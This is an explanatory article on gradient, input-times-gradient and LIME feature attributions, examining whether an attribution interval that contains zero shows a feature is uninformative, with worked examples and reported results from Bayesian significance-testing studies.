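# Do gradient, input-times-gradient and LIME scores show which features are informative? Reading intervals that contain zero

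## The three scores and the intervals drawn around them

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. A model takes a list of features (a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol level, say) and returns a prediction, such as the risk of a heart attack. An attribution method then gives each feature a number for its part in that prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as any rule that turns a model f and an input x with d features into d numbers, one attribution for each feature.

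Analysts often compute the same attribution many times, for example on a thousand patients, on twenty retrained copies of the model, or by rerunning a randomised method on one patient. They then draw an interval around the results. Suppose the scores for cholesterol run from −0.3 to 0.4. The interval contains zero, so analysts commonly conclude that cholesterol is uninformative and can be dropped from the model. Whether that follows depends on how they computed the score, what changed between computations, and what "uninformative" means.

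### Gradient, input times gradient and LIME

The gradient of feature j is the partial derivative of the model's output with respect to that feature, taken at one input:

gradientⱼ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

The gradient score for feature j is the rate at which the output changes when feature j alone moves by a very small amount. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes gradients as local coefficients, because a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the model near the input with a linear function whose slopes are the gradients. Simonyan and colleagues (2014) used gradients this way to find the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. They took the absolute value, which is often called saliency. The sign matters here because an absolute value is never negative, so its interval cannot straddle zero.

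Gradients also need a model with useful derivatives. A decision tree's output is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero at almost every input, however heavily the tree relies on the feature. For such models, Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* using the output with the feature raised by a fixed step minus the output with it lowered by the same step.

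Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, or by its distance from a baseline x′:

input times gradientⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

The baseline is a reference input that stands for "nothing to explain". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices, including a vector of zeros and the average of the data. With a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to xⱼ · ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ. The gradient alone is a rate, so switching income from thousands of dollars to dollars makes it a thousand times smaller. Multiplying it by the input gives an amount in units of the output, which the switch doesn't change. In a linear model, the amounts for all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the predictions at the input and at the baseline.

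Taimeskhanov and Garreau also proved that, on a smooth model, the scores from a whole class of attribution methods equal input times gradient plus a remainder. The class includes any method that is linear in the model, gives zero to a feature with no effect on the output, and produces scores that always add up to that gap. Under a further continuity condition, the remainder is small when the model curves little.

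LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses no derivatives and needs no access to the model's inner workings. It starts from the input x and generates many perturbed inputs z₁, …, zₙ by changing the feature values at random. It queries the model at each of them and records the outputs f(zᵢ). Each perturbed input then receives a proximity weight, typically

πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2ν²)

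where Dᵢ is the distance from zᵢ to x, and the kernel width ν sets how quickly the weight fades with distance. Finally LIME fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, choosing the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁, …, β_d that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − β_d zᵢd)² + penalty

The coefficient βⱼ is the attribution of feature j. According to its documentation, the LIME software package defaults to 5,000 perturbed inputs for tabular data, a kernel width of 0.75√d, and ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients. By default, the package centres its random draws for numeric features on the mean of the training data, so only the weights make the explanation local. Users can centre the draws on the input being explained instead.

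Another default changes what the score means. Unless the user turns the option off, the package cuts every numeric feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the steps that follow. For each feature of each perturbed input, LIME picks a bin at random and draws a value from it. The model receives these values, but the linear fit receives a 1 for each value in the same bin as the original input and a 0 for each value outside it. The coefficient therefore compares being in that bin with being in some other bin, and is no longer a slope. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of LIME, likewise concludes that binning removes the obvious link with the gradient.

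The scores are easy to compare on a toy model with two features, f(a, b) = 2a + 0b, at the input a = 3, b = 1.

| Score | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Input times gradient, baseline zero | 6 | 0 |
| LIME without bins | 2 | 0 |
| LIME with four bins, training values of a spread evenly from 0 to 8 | about −2.67 | about 0 |

The gradients are the model's own coefficients, as they are for every linear model. Input times gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 for a and 1 × 0 = 0 for b. A baseline of a′ = 5 would turn the 6 into (3 − 5) × 2 = −4, so even the sign of this score depends on the reference. For LIME without bins, suppose the perturbed inputs include (2.5, 1.8) and (3.4, 0.2). The model returns 5.0 and 6.8, and every other output is likewise exactly twice the value of a. Coefficients of 2 and 0 fit all the points without error, whatever the weights. (The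 ridge penalty pulls the 2 very slightly towards zero, and software that standardises the features first would report 2 per unit of standard deviation.)

The binned result follows from a formula that Garreau and von Luxburg proved. For a linear model, as the number of perturbed inputs grows, LIME's coefficient approaches the model's coefficient multiplied by a difference, which is the feature's mean in the input's own bin minus the average of its means in the other bins. Here the bins are 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–8, with means 1, 3, 5 and 7. The input is in the bin with mean 3, the other means average 4.33, and 2 × (3 − 4.33) = −2.67. The score is negative because a = 3 is low for this feature, even though raising a always raises the output. If the input's bin is in the middle, the difference can be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg explained one linear model at one input, and changing only the number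 of bins, from four to five, brought all the coefficients close to zero.

### What varies when a score has a distribution

An attribution distribution is the spread of one feature's attribution when something changes between computations. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) treats an explanation as a function of the input, the model and the explainer's parameters. The spread can come from the inputs, the trained model or the explainer's random draws, and it means something different in each case, even when the histograms look alike.

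Suppose the analyst keeps one model and computes the attribution for many inputs. The scores then differ because the feature really does have different effects in different cases. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, use two simple functions that show this. The function ReLU(x) returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise, so its gradient is 0 for every negative input and 1 for every positive one. The gradient of cos(x) is −sin(x). If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, those gradients run from about 0.84 down to −0.84 and average zero, although the feature moves the output almost everywhere. None of this spread is error. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same inputs will get the same numbers, and adding more inputs will only trace the same distribution more finely. (*Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* studies a narrower kind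 of input variation, small perturbations around a single input, which is the relevant kind when the measurements themselves are noisy.)

To get a distribution over trained models, the analyst keeps the input fixed and changes the model. Retraining with different random seeds shows how much the attribution depends on the initialisation and the order of the training examples. Training on bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn with replacement from the original one, also shows how much the result depends on which examples happened to be in the data. The analyst can instead use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior. Each draw from the posterior is a complete network with its own attributions, and Liu and colleagues use such draws. In the toy example, a fitted model would almost never give b a coefficient of exactly zero. Retraining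 might produce 0.04, then −0.02, then 0.01, which raises the question of whether the true coefficient could be zero.

The last distribution comes from randomness in the explainer itself. With the model and input fixed, the gradient and input-times-gradient scores each have a single value, but LIME draws its perturbed inputs at random, so its scores can differ between runs. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) reports significant uncertainty in each feature's score when an explainer runs several times with identical settings. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), citing earlier work by Slack and colleagues, reports that the random noise and the number of perturbed samples can change the rank order of the important features. Because of this randomness, Garreau and von Luxburg usually ran LIME 100 times per input and showed the coefficients as box plots.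 They also proved that the coefficients concentrate around a fixed value as the number of perturbed inputs grows, so a user can reduce the spread by querying the model on more of them. In the binned toy example with 5,000 perturbed inputs, the coefficient of b would scatter around zero from run to run, mostly within 0.3 of it. Without bins there would be almost no scatter, since every set of perturbed points leads to the same line.

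The distributions are easy to confuse, especially because "bootstrap" can refer to different procedures. A bootstrap over training data produces new models. Ahn and colleagues instead keep the model fixed, take its recorded outputs at the inputs nearest to the one they want to explain, and repeatedly fit a small polynomial to random subsets of those points. The spread of these fits shows how precisely a limited set of outputs determines the gradient of one existing model, but not whether a model trained on other data would have a similar gradient. Pooling scores from 200 patients and ten retrained models into a single histogram also causes confusion, because it mixes real differences between patients with uncertainty about the model, and nobody can separate the two by looking at the histogram.

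### Confidence intervals, credible intervals and percentile ranges

The intervals come in several kinds. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure with a long-run guarantee: if researchers repeatedly drew new samples and built an interval from each, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. This guarantee requires a true value, such as the gradient of a particular model or the average gradient over a population. It also rests on assumptions, usually including that the fitted form is correct. Ahn and colleagues break that assumption because they fit a polynomial that only approximates the model. They therefore call their results "uncertainty intervals" and do not promise 95% coverage, meaning that 95% of the intervals would contain the true gradient.

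Given the prior, the data and the assumed form of the model, a quantity lies inside its 95% credible interval with probability 0.95. The full Bayesian significance test uses a related set, which contains all values whose posterior density is higher than the density at zero. *Bayesian test of significance for conditional independence* (2013) describes the test, and Liu and colleagues apply it to neural networks.

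A percentile range only describes the scores. An analyst sorts them, cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5%, and reports the range of the rest. The calculation does not refer to a true value. Percentiles can serve as a confidence interval if the scores come from a suitable bootstrap, or as a credible interval if they come from a posterior, but percentiles of scores across inputs are neither.

The choice between these intervals can reverse the conclusion about a feature. If a feature's gradient is +1 for 60% of patients and −1 for the other 40%, the 95% percentile range over patients runs from −1 to 1 and contains zero, however many patients the analyst adds. The average gradient is 0.2, and with 10,000 randomly chosen patients a 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 0.18 to 0.22, which excludes zero. Both intervals are correct. The percentile range describes how the gradient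 varies among patients, while the confidence interval estimates its mean, which is far from every actual patient's gradient.

### Three senses of "informative"

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that much confusion about feature importance comes from using one word for several kinds of relevance. They define each kind by what it means for a feature to have none of it. Three of their definitions are enough here. In them, Y is the target, the real-world outcome that the model predicts.

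A feature Xⱼ is marginally informative if, taken alone, it is statistically dependent on the target Y, meaning that the mutual information I(Xⱼ; Y) is greater than zero.

A feature Xⱼ is conditionally informative if it contains information about the target Y that all the other features, X₋ⱼ, do not, that is, if I(Xⱼ; Y | X₋ⱼ) > 0.

A feature is functionally relevant to a model f if changing that feature alone can change f's output. If it is functionally irrelevant, some function of the other features gives the same output as f at every possible input. This definition depends only on the model, not on the target or the distribution of the data.

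A feature can have one of these properties without another, as two small examples show. Let two features be independent coin flips, and let the target be 1 exactly when the coins differ. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict the target, so neither is marginally informative. Knowing both determines the target, so each is conditionally informative given the other. Raskutti and colleagues instead take two identical features x₁ and x₂, a target equal to both, and the model f = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Each feature is marginally informative because it determines the target on its own, but neither is conditionally informative because the other already determines it. Both are functionally relevant because changing either one changes the model's output; for example, f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. The model f = x₂ makes the same predictions on all real data, where the two features are always equal, but x₁ is functionally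 irrelevant in that model.

A gradient gives direct evidence only about functional relevance, and only at one input. Raskutti and colleagues order the functional definitions by how much of the input space they cover. If the output does not depend on a feature anywhere, it does not depend on it near a given input, and if it does not depend on it near that input, the gradient there is zero. The converse of each implication can fail. In the toy model, b has zero gradient everywhere and is functionally irrelevant, but it may still carry information about the real outcome the model was built to predict.

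### The zero-interval rule and the dispute over it

The practice described at the beginning is called the zero-interval rule here. An analyst chooses a score that keeps its sign, a source of variation and a level such as 95%, then computes the attribution of feature j repeatedly and builds an interval [Lⱼ, Uⱼ] from the results. If Lⱼ ≤ 0 ≤ Uⱼ, the analyst calls feature j uninformative.

The rule does not specify the score, the source of variation, the kind of interval or the meaning of "uninformative", and these choices can determine whether it keeps a feature. If a in the toy model is spread evenly between −5 and 5, its input-times-gradient scores have a 95% percentile range from −9.5 to 9.5. This range contains zero, so the rule discards the only feature that the model uses. The gradient with respect to a is 2 at all of the same inputs, so the rule keeps a when applied to gradients.

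Defenders of the rule have a more careful version in mind, which works as a significance test. In linear regression, statisticians routinely test whether a coefficient could plausibly be zero, and the gradient of a linear model is that coefficient. Liu and colleagues extend this test to neural networks by fixing the input, varying the network over its posterior, and checking whether a gradient or a LIME coefficient is compatible with zero. The spread then measures uncertainty about a definite quantity, unlike a percentile range over patients.

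Some critics reply that a zero score does not show that the model ignores the feature. A ReLU, for example, has zero gradient at every negative input but still depends on its feature. An average score can also be zero because positive and negative effects cancel, as they do for the cosine. On this view, even a score known to be exactly zero does not justify calling a feature "uninformative" in the functional sense.

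Other critics accept that the scores describe the model but deny that they describe the data. When two features are duplicates, a model may use only one of them, and the other then scores zero even though it predicts the target just as well. A model may also use a suppressor, a feature that is independent of the target, to cancel noise in another feature. The suppressor can then have a large, steady score with an interval far from zero.

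## The case for reading the interval as a significance test

In linear regression, the zero-interval rule is ordinary statistical practice. The analyst assumes that the target follows

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d + noise

and asks whether βⱼ is zero, because a feature with a zero coefficient drops out of the equation. The usual t-test divides the estimated coefficient by its standard error and checks whether the ratio is too far from zero to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for βⱼ contains exactly the values that this test would not reject at the 5% level, so checking the interval for zero is the same as running the test. An estimate of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10 gives an interval of about 0.10 to 0.50, and the analyst rejects zero. With a standard error of 0.20, the interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.69 and the analyst does not.

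Defenders of the rule want to extend this to nonlinear models, with the gradient in place of the coefficient. If the true relationship is y = f₀(x) + noise, where f₀ is an unknown curved function, the gradient to test is the gradient of f₀. *A Sieve Quasi-likelihood Ratio Test for Neural Networks* (2022) states formally that testing whether a feature matters in such a regression is equivalent to testing whether the partial derivative of f₀ with respect to it is zero. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) adds the linear case. A derivative of zero at every input means no association with the target, and a derivative with the same nonzero value at every input means a linear association.

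The function in this argument is f₀, the relationship in the world, and the fitted network serves only as an estimate of it. That partly answers the objection that attributions describe the model and not the data. Suppose the noise is independent of the features, and each feature can still vary when the others are held fixed. Then a feature whose gradient in f₀ is zero everywhere adds nothing to what the other features already tell about the target. It is conditionally uninformative, which is usually what an analyst wants to know before dropping it. (If the feature changed only the amount of noise, its gradient would be zero and it would still be informative.)

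### One number for a gradient that varies

A linear model has one coefficient per feature, but the gradient of a curved function changes from input to input. Horel and Giesecke (2020), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, reduce it to a single number by squaring it and averaging over the inputs:

λⱼ = ∫ (∂f₀(x)/∂xⱼ)² dμ(x)

Here μ sets how much weight each part of the input space receives. Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling, so in the earlier cosine example the average squared gradient is about 0.27 even though the average gradient is zero. The null hypothesis is that λⱼ = 0, which for a smooth function requires a zero gradient wherever μ puts any weight.

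The test also needs the distribution of the estimate of λⱼ under the null hypothesis. Racine (1997) used the bootstrap to obtain this distribution in an earlier test for a different kind of regression. Bootstrapping a neural network takes a lot of computation because each resample requires training a new network, so Horel and Giesecke derive the large-sample distribution instead. Their derivation covers networks with one hidden layer, and the test gives one result for the whole population.

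### The full Bayesian significance test, step by step

Liu and colleagues aimed to remove both restrictions. Their method, nFBST, works with deep networks and can test a feature at a single input. In five steps, it replaces the mathematical derivation with samples from a Bayesian neural network.

1. The analyst fits a Bayesian neural network to the data. The exact posterior over the weights is out of reach for a network of any size, so Liu and colleagues use variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior. They chose a family in which every weight has its own independent normal distribution.
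2. The analyst draws m sets of weights, and so m networks, from that distribution.
3. For one feature at one input, the analyst computes the attribution in each of the m networks, which gives η₁, …, η_m.
4. The analyst estimates the density p of these attributions by placing a small bell curve on each ηᵢ and averaging the curves.
5. The analyst counts the sampled attributions that lie where the density is higher than it is at zero, and subtracts their share from one:

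Ev = 1 − (1/m) · #{i : p(ηᵢ) > p(0)}

The result is the evidence for the hypothesis of no effect. It is close to 1 when few values are more plausible than zero, and close to 0 when almost all of the posterior sits at values more plausible than zero. The calculation is indirect because a continuous posterior gives every single value, including zero, a probability of zero. A Bayes factor, which compares how well the two hypotheses predict the data, is the more familiar alternative, but Liu and colleagues note that it is sensitive to the prior. They also prove that, under certain conditions, when a feature has no effect, the evidence for no effect tends to 1 as the sample grows.

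Suppose the posterior for a gradient is normal with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.08. Every value between 0 and 0.20 has a higher density than zero, and that range holds 79% of the posterior, so the evidence for no effect is the remaining 0.21. If the standard deviation were 0.04, the same range would hold 98.8% and the evidence would be 0.012. For a normal posterior, the evidence equals the two-sided p-value obtained by treating the mean as an estimate and the standard deviation as its standard error.

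The evidence is at least 0.05 exactly when the 95% highest-density region contains zero. This region consists of all the values whose density is at least some threshold k, chosen so that the region holds 95% of the posterior. If zero is inside the region, p(0) is at least k, so every value with a density above p(0) is also inside. These values therefore hold at most 95% of the posterior, and the evidence is at least 0.05. If zero is outside, p(0) is below k, so the values with a density above p(0) include the whole region and some others. They hold more than 95% of the posterior, and the evidence is below 0.05. In the example, the region contains zero with the larger standard deviation, where it runs from −0.06 to 0.26, but not with the smaller one, where it runs from 0.02 to 0.18.

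The zero-interval rule with a 95% highest-density region is therefore the same procedure as nFBST with a cut-off of 0.05. This equivalence does not hold for percentile intervals when the posterior is skewed. If the density peaks at zero and trails off to the right, zero is the most plausible value and the evidence for zero is 1, but the 95% percentile interval excludes zero because it drops the lowest 2.5% of the samples.

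To judge a feature as a whole, Liu and colleagues compute the evidence at every input and take a quantile of the results, for which they choose the median. A feature then counts as insignificant overall only if the test finds it insignificant at more than half of the inputs.

### A toy function with one useless feature

Liu and colleagues first tried the method on data from a known function of eight features:

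y = 8 + x₀² + x₁x₂ + cos(x₃) + exp(x₄x₅) + 0.1x₆ + 0x₇ + noise

The features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. Only x₇ has no effect. For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran a t-test on a linear model, a likelihood ratio test (which compares a model with all the features against one that leaves some out) and a test on bootstrap resamples. A small number in any column of the table is evidence that the feature has an effect.

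| Feature | Term in y | t-test, p-value | Likelihood ratio, p-value | Bootstrap, p-value | nFBST with gradients, median evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | x₀² | 0.442 | 0.696 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| x₁ | x₁x₂ | 0.592 | 0.063 | < 0.001 | 0.021 |
| x₂ | x₁x₂ | 0.598 | 0.087 | < 0.001 | 0.029 |
| x₃ | cos(x₃) | 0.838 | 0.813 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| x₄ | exp(x₄x₅) | 0.604 | 0.209 | < 0.001 | 0.005 |
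| x₅ | exp(x₄x₅) | 0.559 | 0.361 | < 0.001 | 0.006 |
| x₆ | 0.1x₆ | < 0.001 | 0.318 | < 0.001 | 0.278 |
| x₇ | none | 0.922 | 0.049 | 0.383 | 0.637 |

The t-test detects only x₆, the weakest of the real features, because x₆ is the only one whose slope does not average to zero. The gradient of x₀², for example, is 2x₀, which is negative as often as it is positive, so the best straight line through the data is flat in that direction. The likelihood ratio test does worse, selecting only x₇ at the 5% level. These failures are a good reason to move from coefficients to gradients in a flexible model.

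With gradients, the median evidence is below 0.03 for x₀ to x₅ and 0.637 for x₇. Two variants of nFBST built on other attribution methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, gave similar results. Liu and colleagues conclude that all of them separate the useless feature from the rest.

That conclusion depends on the cut-off. The median evidence for x₆ is 0.278, above 0.05, so the 95% region contains zero for at least half of the inputs. A zero-interval rule at the usual level would therefore discard x₆ along with x₇. An analyst would need a cut-off between 0.278 and 0.637 to classify all eight features correctly. Liu and colleagues give a level of 0.05 for the classical tests and a quantile of one half for combining the inputs, but their main text does not state a cut-off for the evidence itself.

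The feature x₆ is weak, contributing a variance of about 0.003 against 1 for the noise. But the data contained enough information to detect it, since both the t-test and the bootstrap did so with p-values below 0.001. Detection is easier with the t-test because it estimates a single slope from all the data at once. nFBST has to estimate the slope of a flexible network at each input, and its approximation to the posterior adds further error. So a flexible model detects curved effects that a linear test misses, but its intervals around small effects are wider.

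The bootstrap classified all eight features correctly at the 5% level, so on this function it did better than nFBST would have with a cut-off of 0.05.

### One hundred features

The bootstrap's advantage disappeared in a larger test. Liu and colleagues generated data with 100 independent features, again uniform between −1 and 1, and used a randomly initialised neural network as the true function. They set the weights of the last 50 features to zero, so half of the features were useless. One dataset came from a network with three hidden layers of 20 nodes, the same shape as the network they then trained, and a second came from a network with layers of 16 nodes. Both had 10,000 samples. A third dataset was a tenth the size of the second.

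They scored each method by precision (the share of the selected features that are real), recall (the share of the real features that the method selects) and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. On both large datasets, every version of nFBST reached an F1 of 1, with both gradients and LIME. The t-test reached about 0.9, and the bootstrap only about 0.7 because it selected nearly every feature. The bootstrap's recall was 0.98 but its precision was about 0.54, so it kept more than 40 of the 50 useless features.

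With 1,000 samples, nobody got a perfect score. The last two columns below follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Method, 1,000 samples | Precision | Recall | F1 | Real features missed, of 50 | Useless features kept, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nFBST with gradients | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 8 | 9 |
| nFBST with LIME | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 10 | 7 |
| t-test | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23 | 3 |
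| Likelihood ratio test | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 23 | 4 |
| Bootstrap | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0 | 48 or 49 |

This is an advantage over the classical tests, but the verdict "insignificant" can still be wrong when data are scarce. With gradients, 8 of the 49 features the method classified as insignificant, about one in six, had a real effect. With LIME, 10 of 53 did.

The design also favored the method. The features were independent of each other, so there were no duplicates or suppressors. The noise was small, with a variance of 0.01. The true function was itself a neural network of nearly the same shape as the fitted one, and the useless features had weights of exactly zero. Few real datasets have any of these properties.

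### Single inputs, LIME and pictures of digits

Liu and colleagues used the same simulations to check the significance results for single inputs, which the classical tests do not provide. They computed the gradient of the true function at each input and labelled the feature insignificant there if the gradient fell below a small threshold. They then measured how well each method ranked the significant cases above the insignificant ones. Turning an attribution into nFBST evidence improved the ranking for every attribution method and at every threshold they tried.

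LIME ranked worst, both as a plain score and inside nFBST. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its sampling, since LIME has to estimate a local slope from a limited number of perturbed inputs. The way the labels were made may also have contributed. They came from the gradient at a point, while LIME fits a line over a neighbourhood, so the line can describe the function well there and still disagree with the label.

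The real data had no known answers to compare with. One dataset describes 768 buildings and the heating each one needs. Its eighth feature takes values from 0 to 5, and 0 means the building has no glazing. The evidence for no effect clustered near 1 only when this feature was 0, which Liu and colleagues regard as physically sensible.

They tried input times gradient only on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, and judged the results by eye. The significant pixels formed a messy patch with gradients alone, but showed the digit clearly with input times gradient. This improvement is weak evidence for the score, because if the black background enters the network as zeros, the product is zero at every background pixel whatever the gradient is, and the digit's outline appears automatically. Input times gradient therefore has the least experimental support of the three scores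 as a test statistic.

### How often the interval covers the true value

A credible interval is only as good as the posterior behind it. To use one as a test, an analyst also needs to know how often it would exclude zero when the true value is zero. Jeremiah Zhe Liu (2019), in *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, who is not one of the nFBST team, proved a theorem about this. The importance measure is the squared gradient again, now averaged over the n inputs in the data:

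ψⱼ(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ (∂f(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ)²

The selection rule is the zero-interval rule, applied to a credible interval for ψⱼ.

Applied directly, that rule would never drop a feature, because an average of squared gradients is positive in every network drawn from the posterior, even for a feature that has no effect. If the sampled gradients of such a feature scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, their squares average about 0.01, and the whole interval lies above zero. Jeremiah Liu therefore recentres the measure by subtracting an estimate of this bias. After recentring, the posterior of ψⱼ approaches a normal distribution as the data grow, and a 95% credible interval covers the true value 95% of the time, so it can be used as a confidence interval.

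The coverage theorem supports intervals for features that have an effect better than intervals for features that have none, and the zero-interval rule relies most on the latter. The theorem gives the variance of the limiting normal distribution, which depends on the derivative of the true function with respect to feature j. If the true function ignores the feature, both the derivative and the variance are zero. The limiting distribution is then a single point, and the argument for 95% coverage no longer applies because it divides by the standard deviation.

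The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the true function and that the analyst knows the noise distribution. Computing the exact intervals requires Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that Jeremiah Liu describes as potentially infeasible for large datasets. The variational approximation in nFBST is much faster, but the theorem does not cover it.

Jeremiah Liu also addresses a problem with applying the rule to many features. If each of 100 useless features has an independent 5% chance of being selected by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The remedy is to build simultaneous intervals from the joint posterior of all the features, so that the stated probability applies to all the intervals at once. nFBST tests each feature separately.

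In simulations with five informative features among 200, the recentred intervals reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.98 with 250 to 500 samples. The strongest competitor on average, a permutation test on a random forest, scored between 0.70 and 0.87. With only 25 features in total, the intervals scored between 0.90 and 1.00, but two simple thresholding rules scored 1.00 at every sample size. The interval rule was most useful with many candidate features and little data.

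### Why the other scores can inherit the test

The argument so far concerns gradients. It extends to input times gradient most easily in a linear model. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, work through Bayesian linear regression, where the attribution of feature j is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). If the posterior of the coefficient is normal with mean μⱼ and variance σⱼ², the posterior of the attribution is

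Normal( μⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), σⱼ²(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² )

Multiplying the coefficient by the input's distance from the baseline scales its mean and standard deviation by the same factor. For a fixed input away from the baseline, the interval for the attribution therefore contains zero exactly when the interval for the coefficient does. At the baseline, the attribution is exactly zero with no uncertainty, however large the coefficient. Scores pooled from both sides of the baseline differ in sign, so the two tests can disagree.

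For curved functions, Butler and colleagues use integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiply that average by the distance. They describe the averaged gradient as a nonlinear analogue of a linear model's weight. Plain input times gradient uses only the gradient at the input, so the two scores can differ when the gradient changes along the line.

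Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, link gradients to LIME for networks with ReLU activations. Each hidden node in such a network either passes its input through unchanged or returns zero. As long as no node switches between the two, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so it is exactly linear. Almost every input has a small neighbourhood in which no node switches. Within it, the network's output (before any final conversion, such as to a probability) is a linear model whose coefficients are the gradients.

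A small network shows how this works:

f(a, b) = ReLU(2a + b − 1) − ReLU(a − b)

At a = 1, b = 0.5, both nodes are on, because their inputs are 1.5 and 0.5. Near this point, the function is (2a + b − 1) − (a − b) = a + 2b − 1, so the gradient is 1 for a and 2 for b. At a = 0.5, b = 1, the second node is off and the function is 2a + b − 1, so the gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b. In each region, the gradient is the function's exact slope.

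If LIME draws all of its perturbed inputs from inside one such region, every output lies on the same plane, and the linear fit recovers it. Høyheim and colleagues prove that LIME's coefficients converge to the gradients as the number of perturbed inputs grows. This holds for a fit without a penalty, on the raw feature values, in a small enough neighbourhood. LIME's default settings for tabular data meet none of these conditions, because they use a ridge penalty, binned features and a wide kernel. An analyst who wants to read a LIME interval as a test of a local slope has to change all three settings.

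Høyheim and colleagues take the interval from the percentiles of the exact slopes across networks drawn from the posterior. In a network trained on a linear problem, they found the same slopes at all three inputs they examined. In a network that predicts the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, the slope for one of the weight measurements differed at each of three inputs. They plot the slopes as bars with 95% error bars.

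Høyheim and colleagues present those error bars as information about the "magnitude and certainty of each covariate's impact" (a covariate is a feature). To select features, they instead use a separate part of the model. Every weight in their network has an on/off indicator, and the posterior gives the probability that the indicator is on. They remove weights with a probability of 0.5 or less, and a feature stays if at least one path of remaining weights connects it to the output. Features can also connect directly to later layers, so the network can shrink to a linear model when that is enough for the data.

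They tested this selection on data with a deliberately redundant feature. The target depended only on x₁ and x₂, while x₃ was a mixture of x₁ and independent noise, and x₄ was pure noise. In all ten training runs per setting, the networks kept x₁ and x₂ and dropped x₄. They also dropped x₃ in every run when x₁ made up a tenth of the mixture. When x₁ made up nine tenths, giving x₁ and x₃ a correlation of about 0.99, they kept x₃ in every run, although it added essentially no information beyond x₁. On the linear data, one version of the method kept x₃ even at an equal mixture, where the correlation was about 0.71.

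For comparison, Høyheim and colleagues ran a purely linear Bayesian model, which treated the near-duplicates differently. On their nonlinear data, at the strongest dependence, one version of this model kept exactly two features in every run. It always kept x₂, along with x₁ in half of the runs and x₃ in the other half.

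## The case that a zero score does not show the model ignores the feature

A significance test can show that a score is compatible with zero, but this justifies dropping the feature only if a zero score means that the model ignores it. With gradients, input times gradient and LIME, a zero score often doesn't mean that. The problem remains even when the analyst knows the model exactly and computes every score without noise, so sampling error is not the cause. Most of the examples below therefore use known functions.

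### Targeting a kind of irrelevance and identifying it

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish between targeting a kind of irrelevance and identifying it. A method targets it when its score measures the corresponding kind of relevance, and identifies it when the score is zero for exactly the irrelevant features. Correlation and mutual information, for example, both target marginal irrelevance, but only mutual information identifies it. If X is normal with mean zero and Y = X², their correlation is zero even though X determines Y.

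For a model f and a feature j, they define three kinds of functional irrelevance:

- **Global:** some function g of the other features satisfies f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) at every possible input.
- **Local at x:** the same equation holds at every input in some neighbourhood of x.
- **Pointwise at x:** the partial derivative ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ is zero.

If a feature is globally irrelevant to a smooth model, it is locally irrelevant at every point, and if it is locally irrelevant at a point, the model has zero slope in that feature there. Neither implication holds in reverse. The feature in ReLU(x) is locally irrelevant at x = −1 but not globally irrelevant, and x² has zero slope at x = 0 but is not flat on any neighbourhood of that point.

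A gradient measures pointwise irrelevance, so it is zero whenever the model ignores a feature. Raskutti and colleagues call this a one-way null guarantee. A nonzero gradient therefore proves that the model uses the feature. Input times gradient has the same guarantee, since a zero gradient makes the product zero. LIME has a similar one. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that its default version gives unused features a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The zero-interval rule requires the converse, that a feature with a zero score is unused, and none of the three scores guarantees this at a single input.

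Raskutti and colleagues note that, under regularity conditions, a model is constant in a feature, and so ignores it, if the derivative with respect to that feature is zero throughout the relevant range. The conditions rule out gaps in the range. Suppose a model's output is 0 when x is below −0.5, rises smoothly to 1 between −0.5 and 0.5, and stays at 1 above that. If the data contain no values between −0.5 and 0.5, the gradient is zero at every observed input, although the feature determines whether the output is 0 or 1.

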